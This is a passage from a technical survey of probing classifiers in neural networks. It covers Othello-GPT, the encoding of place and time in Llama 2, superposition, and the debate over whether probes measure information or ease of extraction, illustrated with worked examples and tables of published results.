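The label can also be a quantity, such as an angle or a year. The probe then predicts the weighted sum itself, without a threshold. A common score for such *regression* probes is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1. Always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

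Shkolnikov (2026) used regression probes to measure how far the fingers are bent in photographs of hands. The probes trained on 6,400 images and predicted one angle per finger from a vector averaged over the whole image. The best probe used SigLIP 2, one of the image networks in the DINOv3 comparison, and was off by 6.14° on average, with an $R^2$ of 0.559. Probes on four other image networks, trained in different ways, did practically as well.

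Shkolnikov also asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that can discuss images, to state the angles in text. With three worked examples in the prompt, its answers were off by 20.0°, which is worse than always guessing each finger's average. That guess would be off by less than 14° because the angles vary so little. A linear probe on the same model's activations was off by 7.28°. After light fine-tuning on 2,000 images, the model's text answers were off by 7.45°. That fits Shkolnikov's explanation that the model already encoded the angles but had not learned to put them into words.

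The best layer depended on the kind of network. In image networks with 24 layers, $R^2$ rose from between 0.11 and 0.28 at layer 4 to about 0.55 between layers 16 and 20, then fell slightly. In the language part of Gemma 3, another model that accepts images, $R^2$ was highest at the start, at 0.505, and fell to 0.181 by the last layer. Probing only the last layer would have suggested that Gemma encodes little about hands. The decline did not occur with every property. Image networks and language models did about equally well on the orientation of rigid objects.

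Shkolnikov chose the layers and settings on the test images, which can inflate scores. Rechecking the five best networks with nested cross-validation changed their $R^2$ by at most 0.006.

Probes also worked on parts of a layer. An attention step consists of several *heads* that run in parallel, each contributing part of the update. In one layer of DINOv2, Shkolnikov probed each of the 16 heads separately. The probes' $R^2$ ranged from 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.523 for the whole layer, and no head specialised in a particular joint.

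### The board state in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A player has to know the colour of every disc to work out which moves are legal, and a disc can change colour many times during a game.

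In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, written as the names of the squares, with no picture of the board and no rules. On new games, the move that the trained network ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible.

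Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The lowest error rate for linear probes at any layer was 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on an untrained network. MLP probes got the error down to 1.7%, though on the untrained network they did hardly better than linear probes. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

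A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" or "white". With these labels, a linear probe was almost perfect. The two studies measured slightly different error rates for the original labels, so the table gives both.

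| Labels for each square | Probe | Study | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | Li and colleagues | 20.4% |
| Black, white, empty | MLP | Li and colleagues | 1.7% |
| Black, white, empty | Linear | Nanda and colleagues | 25.0% |
| Black, white, empty | MLP | Nanda and colleagues | 1.3% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | Nanda and colleagues | 0.4% |

The two sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but they are very different for a linear probe. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let $t$ be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Then

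$$\text{colour} = m \times t$$

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. If the activations encode $m$ and $t$ along two separate directions, black and white discs lie at opposite corners of a square, the arrangement that defeats a linear probe but not an MLP probe.

The linear probe therefore did fail, but only with one way of labelling the board. Both groups also changed the activations and found that the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar results from linear probes on smaller versions of the network. Even a single-layer version made legal moves about 95% of the time.

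### Places and dates in language models

Othello-GPT is a tiny model of an artificial world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether ordinary language models, the Llama 2 family, encode locations and dates. They ran the names of tens of thousands of places, people, works and news events through the models and recorded the vector for the last token of each name. They used linear regression probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these vectors.

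The table gives $R^2$ on names the probes were not trained on, for the smallest and largest models (7 billion and 70 billion weights).

| What the probe predicts | Linear, 7 billion | Linear, 70 billion | MLP, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places around the world | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
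| Year a historical figure died | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

MLP probes were hardly better than linear ones, and sometimes worse, so a weighted sum could read the information about as well as a more flexible probe. The New York list includes many obscure schools, bridges and housing projects, which makes its low scores less surprising. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the coordinates made little difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores noticeably.

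A good score doesn't prove that the model has a map. Suppose it encodes only which country each place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A linear probe could give each country's direction a weight equal to that country's latitude, and so place each town at the centre of its country. The geography would then come from the probe's training labels.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time during training. For each place, they measured error as the share of all places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than the place itself. A perfect probe would score 0 and a random one 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out of training. The probes generally put an unseen country in the right direction relative to the others, but not at the right distance. For historical figures from an unseen century,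 the error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. Gurnee and Tegmark call the result weak evidence that the models encode position itself, since a hierarchy of regions that ignores national borders could also produce it.

They also found single units that respond to place or time. They picked the units whose weights most closely matched the direction the probe had learned. In the smallest model, the output of one such unit had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. No one had trained that unit on dates, so the correlation can't come from a probe's labels.

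The result extends beyond Llama. *More than Correlation* (2023) used linear probes to read the coordinates of cities from two language models with other designs, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. In DeBERTa-v2, the probes' scores stabilised around the 12th of 24 layers.

People chose latitude and year as labels, just as they chose "black" and "white" in Othello. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, reanalyzed Gurnee and Tegmark's data with a method that chooses the labels as well as the probe's weights. For dates, it searches for the smooth function of the date that a linear probe can predict best, then for the best-predicted function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the smallest Llama 2 model, the first function was very close to the year itself. For places in the United States, a linear probe could predict the first function better than either latitude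 or longitude.

Combinations of the best functions picked out individual decades and many individual states, so the model may still store position partly as membership of regions. But Modell chose the combinations with a procedure that favours functions concentrated in a small area, so the result doesn't prove that the model has a separate feature for each state.

### What a failed probe shows

In Othello, a probe that had failed worked once it was given better labels. When a probe fails on images, the cause is often the step that combines many patch vectors into one. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) changed only this step and kept the image network, SigLIP, frozen. SigLIP produces 729 patch vectors per image.

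Their test images show one small target, such as a red circle, among 10 to 50 other objects. The probe has to identify the target's colour and shape from six possible answers. Some of the other objects share the target's colour and others share its shape, but none shares both. Each test image also comes in edited versions, in which the target's colour or shape is swapped with another object's, so the total numbers of colours and shapes stay the same. A probe gets credit only if it is right on both the original and the edited version, which would happen 2.8% of the time with random guessing.

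The researchers compared three ways of combining the patches. One is the plain average. Another, the "foveated" readout, takes its name from the fovea, the part of the eye with the sharpest vision. It works like the attention probes for text, giving each patch vector $x_i$ a score $s_i$ and then a weight:

$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Each patch's score is computed from a weighted sum of its activations. Training sets these weights along with the rest of the probe, using only the correct answers, not the target's location. The remaining readout averages only the patches that the researchers have marked as containing the target.

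With the plain average, the probe was right on 3.5% of the pairs, about the same as guessing. It reached 93.5% with the foveated readout and 99.3% with the marked-patch readout. When the target was alone in the image, every readout gave at least 99.6% accuracy on single images. The patch vectors therefore did encode the colour and shape, but averaging the vectors made this information very hard to recover.

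This is because a change to the target that affects $M$ of $N$ patches moves the average by only $M/N$ times as much as it moves those patches. For 6 patches out of 729, that is less than 1%. Changes in the other objects affect many more patches. Varying them changed the averaged vectors 7 to 15 times as much as changing the target did, but changed the foveated vectors only about 0.3 times as much.

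The averaging probe did much better on ordinary single images. It was right about 66% of the time with 10 to 19 other objects and about 45% with 40 or more, compared with 17% for guessing. It apparently relied on the overall numbers of colours and shapes in the scene, which is why it did worse on the edited images. An easy test can hide a failure of the readout as well as a failure of the network.

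Real photographs gave the same ranking but much lower scores. The researchers asked two questions about each photograph, such as the colour of the upper animal and of the lower one, and counted a pair only if both answers were right. A probe scored 4.3% from the average, 17.0% from a foveated readout guided by the question, and 33.0% from the marked patches. A probe given only the question scored 2.3%. Even the 33.0% doesn't show how much the network encodes, because the photographs' labels contain errors and many objects have more than one colour.

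Replacing the small MLP in these probes with a linear classifier made little difference. With marked patches, the linear probe still reached 99.3% on the artificial images, so the MLP's extra power can't explain the result.

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) measures how much this choice matters on ImageNet by comparing ordinary linear probes with *attentive* probes. Attentive probes use several sets of attention weights, so one set can focus on an animal's head and another on its feet. The table gives the percentage of images each probe classified correctly.

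| Network | How the network learned | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | Generating images by removing noise | 32.7 | 57.0 |
| SimMIM | Filling in hidden patches | 51.5 | 65.1 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| BYOL | Matching altered versions of an image | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| DINOv2 | Matching altered versions and predicting hidden patches | 85.2 | 85.6 |

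Switching from a linear to an attentive probe raised scores most for networks trained to get individual patches right, and only slightly for those trained to produce a good vector for the whole image. This changed some rankings: MAE, the masked autoencoder of He and colleagues, was 6.6 points behind BYOL with a linear probe but slightly ahead with an attentive one. The difference helps explain why linear probes predicted fine-tuned scores so poorly for patch-trained networks, although fine-tuning still raised MAE's score further, to 83.6%.

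Choosing the right patches evidently accounts for at least part of an attentive probe's gain over a linear one, even though attentive probes usually have more weights. One small attentive probe reached 70.3% on MAE with about a quarter as many weights as the linear probe, which scored 67.7%.

Combining the vectors with attention helps with some pictures but not others. When Shkolnikov probed which way people were facing, attention raised DINOv2's $R^2$ from 0.532 to 0.892, because the faces filled only part of each picture. It didn't help with tightly cropped pictures of objects. A probe's failure is therefore much better evidence that a property is missing if probes using other layers and other ways of combining the vectors also fail.

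### More features than dimensions

Even with good labels and the right tokens, a linear probe can fail because of how a network encodes information in a vector. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, at most 1,000 directions can all be at right angles to each other. A language model probably needs to represent far more features than that, from "is in French" to "is about chess". *Superposition* is the idea that a network gives features directions that are not quite at right angles, so that it can represent more features than the space has dimensions.

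The drawback is that features interfere, so each one slightly affects the readings of the others. This is tolerable if few features are present at once. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic demonstrated the effect in toy networks trained on data with known features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes measuring it by estimating how many units a layer would need to carry its features without interference and comparing that with the number it has.

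A small example shows what superposition does to a probe. Suppose a network has only two activations but represents five features, A to E. It gives them directions of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart. A points along the first axis, so a probe for A can simply read the first activation:

| Features present | First activation |
|---|---|
| A | 1.00 |
| B or E alone | 0.31 |
| C or D alone | −0.81 |
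| A and C | 0.19 |
| B and E | 0.62 |

A threshold of 0.65 separates A from the others perfectly when only one feature is present at a time. But the probe fails on new combinations. A and C together score only 0.19, so the probe misses A, while B and E together score 0.62 even though A is absent.

Choosing a different direction or threshold does not help. The points for "A", "A and C" and "A and D" form a triangle, and the point for "B and E" lies inside it. Any flat boundary that puts the triangle's three corners on one side also puts "B and E" on that side, even though it does not contain A. But if each feature is simply on or off, all the single features and pairs lie at different points, so the features present can still be identified from the vector.

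Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make the general version of this argument in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. A boundary that is flat in the space of features may not stay flat once the network squeezes them into fewer dimensions. They favour *sparse coding*, which searches, for each vector separately, for a small set of features that adds up to it. In the example, the search would find that B and E add up to the point at 0.62. But if features can also be weakly present, A at 62% strength gives exactly the same point, and no method can tell from that vector alone which features produced it. Such coincidences should be rarer with many more dimensions.

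### Sparse autoencoders as probe inputs

Many researchers try to undo superposition with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than its input vector. The network learns to reproduce this vector while keeping nearly all its hidden units at zero. Ideally, each hidden unit then stands for one feature, and a probe can use these units in place of the original activations.

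A sparse autoencoder computes its features in a single pass, without searching for the best combination for each vector. Barin-Pacela and colleagues find that this causes errors on new combinations of features, and that more training data, more hidden units or a different degree of sparsity does not remove them. Their experiments include activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They conclude that the main difficulty is learning the right directions for the features. The search that sparse coding performs for each vector helps little if those directions are wrong, so sparse coding is not yet ready to replace probes on large models.

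*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, tested whether probes work better on features from sparse autoencoders. Such features could help, especially when labels are scarce or unreliable, because a probe could pick a few meaningful ones instead of weighing thousands of mixed activations. The tests covered four difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes on the autoencoders' features did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing among them all brought no consistent improvement over choosing among the ordinary methods alone.

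## Does a probe measure information or ease of access?

Probes usually do better on the later layers of a network, even though a basic theorem of information theory implies that later layers can't contain more information about the input than earlier ones. This conflicts with how researchers often describe a probe's score, as a measure of how much information a layer contains about a property.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a property $Z$ has each value $z$ with probability $p(z)$, its *entropy* is

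$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Suppose half of a set of savannah photographs show a lion. The uncertainty about whether a given photograph shows one is then 1 bit. The *mutual information* between the property and a representation $R$ is the amount by which knowing the representation reduces this uncertainty:

$$I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R)$$

If each photograph's vector determines the answer, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the best guess from the vector is wrong 10% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

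The theorem is the *data processing inequality*. If a network computes a later layer $R_2$ entirely from an earlier layer $R_1$, then

$$I(Z;R_2) \le I(Z;R_1)$$

Anyone who has $R_1$ can run the remaining layers to obtain $R_2$, so they can predict from $R_1$ anything they could predict from $R_2$.

The inequality applies to whole layers, so all the token vectors of a layer together can't contain more information than those of the layer before. A single token's vector can still gain information from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from other tokens.

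### Better scores without more information

Alain and Bengio pointed out this apparent contradiction when they introduced their probes. The probe at layer $k$ computes the probability of each kind of object as

$$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W_k h_k + b_k)$$

Some layers of ResNet-50 have hundreds of thousands of activations, so each probe received one number per feature, pooled over all positions in the picture. The table gives the share of held-out pictures that the probes misclassified.

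| Where the probe was attached | Numbers per picture | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1 to 3 | 256 | 0.94 falling to 0.88 |
| Blocks 4 to 7 | 512 | 0.87 falling to 0.76 |
| Blocks 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 0.77 falling to 0.51 |
| Blocks 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 0.41 falling to 0.31 |

The error went up only once, by 0.01 between blocks 7 and 8. Part of the overall improvement may come from the pooling, since the later probes received more numbers and the input probe received only three, one per colour. But the error also fell within each group of blocks, where every probe received the same number of inputs. In Inception v3, another image network, Alain and Bengio gave most probes 1,000 randomly chosen activations each and saw a similarly gradual improvement.

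In their smallest experiment, they probed a network for recognising handwritten digits before it had any training. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers, mostly at the first step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Random weights can't add information about which digit a picture shows, so the layers must have put the existing information into a form that a linear classifier can use more easily.

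Alain and Bengio conclude that networks produce representations that are useful for further computation, and that the amount of information in them doesn't matter. They illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hex dump of the same file, which shows its contents as rows of digits and letters. The hex dump contains at least as much information, but a person would need the picture to recognize the danger in time to run away.

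The square from earlier sections illustrates this with numbers. Suppose a layer has two independent activations, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a sentence is in the past tense exactly when they are equal. The two activations determine the tense, so the mutual information is 1 bit, but the best linear probe still misclassifies a quarter of the sentences. If the next layer computes the product $a \times b$, the mutual information remains 1 bit, but a linear probe can now classify every sentence correctly.

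Probes of this kind can also reveal faults that do not show up in the training loss. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network, too deep to train in the ordinary way, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the opposite view. They argue that if probing is meant to find out how much information a representation contains, it should estimate the mutual information. Nobody knows the true probabilities needed to calculate it, but a probe provides a bound. Let $H_q(Z \mid R)$ be the average loss in bits of a probe $q$, that is, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the correct label. On average over all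 possible examples, this loss can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so

$$I(Z;R) \ge H(Z) - H_q(Z \mid R)$$

For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy $H(Z)$ at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the mutual information is at least 3.38 bits. A probe with a loss of 0.50 bits would have given a lower bound of only 3.11 bits. A better probe brings the bound closer to the true value, so on this view researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLP probes of different sizes for each estimate and kept the best.

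The argument has an awkward consequence. Suppose that no two sentences produce the same representations. Then someone with enough computing power could work backwards from the representations $R$ to the sentence $S$. The data processing inequality now applies in both directions:

$$I(Z;R) \le I(Z;S) \quad\text{and}\quad I(Z;S) \le I(Z;R)$$

BERT's vectors must contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, and so must a text file of the sentence. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well text determines grammar, which is a fact about the language and not about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that, by their definition, looking for syntax in such vectors makes little sense.

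In 2020, it was plausible but unproven that different sentences always produce different vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for transformers that process text from left to right. If the starting weights are random and training consists of finitely many ordinary gradient steps, then with probability 1 any two different prompts produce different vectors at the last token. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions. The researchers also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several trained models and found no two prompts with the same vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

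They also recovered prompts from the vectors. The first token's vector depends only on that token, so a program can try tokens until one produces a match, then do the same for the second token, and so on. Given the vectors for every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small, their program reconstructed all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour per prompt. Recovering a whole prompt efficiently from the last vector alone remained an open problem. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says that only one prompt matches the vectors, and the difficulty is finding it efficiently.

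The theorem holds both before and after training, so an untrained transformer's last vector identifies the prompt just as a trained one's does. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish the two networks. Nikolaou and colleagues also note that a probe's failure on such a vector can't show that information about the text is missing.

This matters for language models because their probe scores often stop rising before the last layer. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested the vectors from every layer of several models on 32 tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%. They suggest that the middle layers balance keeping useful information against discarding noise. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates this account by finding that the most compressed layers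 don't have the best embeddings. In models that the theorem covers, a drop in scores at the last layers can't mean that those layers as a whole have lost the information. The information may have become harder to extract, or averaging the token vectors may have blurred it.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues also suggest that the difficulty lies in extracting the information. They compared BERT with fastText, which has one fixed vector per word, in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about parts of speech, because they identify the word as well as its context. But probes did better on BERT's vectors in only five languages. In Turkish, the best probe had a loss of 0.36 bits on BERT's vectors and 0.23 bits on fastText's. The researchers attribute such results to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data and call for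 a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

### Information that a particular kind of probe can use

In *Conditional probing*, a direct reply, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the mathematics but conclude that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information. They give the example of a representation that assigns each sentence a unique whole number. This representation has the same mutual information with every grammatical property as BERT's vectors, but it is useless to anyone without a table of all the sentences.

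As a replacement, they use a measure from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The researcher first chooses a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Z)\big]$$

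*Usable information*, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction in loss compared with the best prediction that ignores the representation:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid R)$$

If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no mutual information with the sender's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could have broken the code, but it adds a great deal of usable information for any ordinary reader.

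In the example with $a$ and $b$, a logistic regression probe can use 0 bits of information from the original two activations, because its loss is lowest when it gives every sentence a probability of 50%. A flat boundary could classify three quarters of the sentences correctly, but the loss would be higher. Once the next layer has computed $a \times b$, the probe can use the full 1 bit.

Hewitt and colleagues show how this measure can correct a misreading. Earlier studies had subtracted a probe's score on the starting vectors from its score on a later layer. By this method, ELMo's two upper layers offered 0.20 and 0.16 bits more about parts of speech than the starting vectors, so the information seemed to decline from the first of these layers to the second. But the difference also shrinks when a fact about the word itself becomes harder to read in the later layer. Hewitt and colleagues instead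 compared a probe given both the starting vector and the later vector with a probe given only the starting vector. The later layers then added 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so about half of the apparent decline was in information that the starting vectors already provided.

Some researchers still confuse the amount of information with ease of access. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of networks that make predictions from tables of data, uses a logistic regression probe's score to approximate mutual information. But a rise in that score from one layer to the next may only mean that the information has become easier for logistic regression to use.

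The problem arises outside probing too. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. AlphaZero clearly learned a lot, but by the standard measures, computation on a few simple rules can't produce much new information. The paper too resolves this conflict by defining information relative to an observer with limited computing power.

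### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Usable information depends on the best probe in a family and does not reflect how hard that probe is to find. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also account for this difficulty. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations of a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The easier the labels are to predict from the representations, the shorter her message can be. The length of the shortest message is the *minimum description length*, or MDL. It can be calculated from the probe's probabilities, so no message has to be sent.

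Bob also needs the probe, and its cost has to count. Otherwise a probe that had memorised every label would seem to make the message almost free. In the *online code*, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the labels in blocks, and after each block both of them train the same probe on all the labels sent so far. They then use it to encode the next block. With $K$ classes and blocks ending at labels $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total length is

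$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(z_j \mid h_j)$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. The first block costs the full price because there is no trained probe yet.

Suppose Alice has 16 tense labels, each past or present, and sends them in blocks of 4, 4 and 8. The table shows the probability that the probe gives to each correct label under two representations.

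| Block | Representation A | Representation B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels 1 to 4, no probe | 4 × 1 = 4 bits | 4 × 1 = 4 bits |
| Labels 5 to 8, probe trained on 4 | probability 0.71, 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits | probability 0.50, 4 × 1 = 4 bits |
| Labels 9 to 16, probe trained on 8 | probability 0.84, 8 × 0.25 = 2 bits | probability 0.71, 8 × 0.5 = 4 bits |
| Total | 8 bits | 12 bits |

Probes trained on all 16 labels might be equally accurate on new sentences, but A has the shorter code because its probe learned the rule from fewer examples. Without a probe, the labels would take 16 bits. Dividing 16 by each code length gives a compression score of 2 for A and 1.33 for B. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses this score to compare languages whose datasets differ in size.

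Voita and Titov also tried a *variational code*, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, with less precision for weights that matter less. This takes more programming but also shows how large a probe the task requires. The two codes gave similar results.

### Real labels, random labels and untrained networks

Voita and Titov tested the method on a case where accuracy is known to mislead. They trained MLP probes on ELMo's vectors to predict either a word's real part of speech or a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The table gives the accuracy and the online code length in thousands of bits.

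| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real labels | Code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the starting vectors, the probe was more accurate with random labels than with real ones. This is possible because the word alone determines its random label, while its real part of speech can depend on the sentence. But the code for the random labels was about 75% longer, since the probe had to learn them word by word.

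The variational code showed the same difference in the size of the probe. Its training procedure removes units that save fewer bits than they take to describe. On the starting vectors, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real labels, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

Code length was also less sensitive to the researcher's choices. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on the starting vectors with ten probe designs. Accuracy was misleading with eight of them, whereas the real labels always had the shorter code. Even changing the random seed could change which of ELMo's upper layers had the more accurate probe, but it didn't change which had the shorter code.

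They then compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the starting vectors. For parts of speech, first-layer accuracy was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, a small difference, but the code was 192,000 bits long with trained weights and 294,000 with random ones. For types of phrase, the untrained network's code was almost twice as long as the trained network's.

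A researcher who uses MDL must still choose a type of probe, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. Alice and Bob must agree in advance on the probe's design and training method, and a different choice could change the code length. The results above show only that the comparisons were stable across the MLP designs that Voita and Titov tried.

### The ranking can depend on the amount of data

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, relate these measures by plotting a probe's loss on new examples against the number of training examples. An ordinary probing score corresponds to one point on this curve. MDL is the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset. Mutual information depends on the loss the curve approaches with unlimited data and a probe flexible enough to learn any rule.

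Two such curves can cross, so which representation is better may depend on the point at which the researcher compares them. In an example from Whitney and colleagues, each input is a string of zeros and ones, and the label depends on whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. One representation is a single digit that matches the label except for random errors, say 10% of the time. The other is the original string.

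The single digit allows 90% accuracy almost immediately but never more. A 100-digit string is nearly useless until the learner has about 100 examples. The learner can then find the secret positions by solving a system of equations, and predict every later label correctly. Sending 100 labels takes roughly 47 bits with the single digit and 100 with the string. Sending 1,000 labels takes roughly 469 bits with the single digit and still about 100 with the string.

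Whitney and colleagues therefore propose choosing the desired loss in advance and counting how many examples a probe needs to reach it. Someone who has to pay for labels would probably find this number more useful than accuracy or MDL.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revise the earlier argument for mutual information in a similar way. They measure how much a representation helps a learner and plot this against the number of examples the learner has seen. With unlimited data, the curve approaches the mutual information if the probe can represent the true rule, and otherwise the usable information for that type of probe. With very little data, the value can be negative. When they trained probes to label grammatical relations from only a few examples, the probes overfitted, and their predictions from the vectors of BERT and similar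 models were worse than predictions made without the vectors.

### A simple probe as a hypothesis

The measures answer different questions, so a representation can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | How well could someone with unlimited data and computing power predict the property? |
| Usable information | How well could the best probe of a chosen type predict it? |
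| Accuracy of a trained probe | How often is this type of probe right after training on this dataset? |
| Minimum description length | How many bits do the labels take, including the cost of learning the rule? |
| Examples needed for a chosen loss | How much labelled data does a probe need to do the task well enough? |

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, compare this to a problem that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough classifier could identify objects from the activity of the retina, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects. A probe of unlimited complexity is suitable for testing whether a prediction is possible at all, but it can't show which layer of a network extracts the relevant information.

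Researchers usually choose a simple probe because it has less capacity to learn the task or memorise the labels. But the choice also determines what the experiment tests. If the question is whether later parts of the network could easily use a property, a linear probe is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for them. Ivanova and colleagues note that most steps from one layer to the next are nonlinear, so the network may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

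If the question is how a network arranges information, the form of the probe is a hypothesis about that arrangement. In Othello-GPT, for example, MLP probes could already recover the board when its squares were labelled by colour. Linear probes failed with those labels but worked with "mine" and "yours", which showed that the network represents the board linearly, relative to the player whose turn it is.

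## Is the probe reading the network or solving the task itself?

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so its accuracy may come more from that training than from anything the network computed. Suppose a network only gave each word its own random vector, so that the vectors distinguished words but did not group them by part of speech. With enough labelled examples, an MLP probe could still learn that the vector for "dog" goes with the label "noun" and the vector for "sing" with "verb". It would also do well on new sentences, because most of their words would have appeared in its training data.

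*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a representation preserves the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose work depends on both skill and materials. To separate the probe's contribution from the representation's, researchers either replace the trained network with an untrained one or replace the real labels with random ones.

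### Untrained networks as a baseline

A random baseline is the score of the same probe on an untrained network. In the BYOL comparison, this baseline was far below the trained network's score, but the gap can be much smaller.

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared recurrent networks trained on translation, text prediction and other tasks with an untrained one. When the probes could use all the available labels, the best trained networks beat the untrained network by only a few percentage points. Similarly, Conneau and colleagues found that an untrained encoder matched a trained one at detecting out-of-place words.

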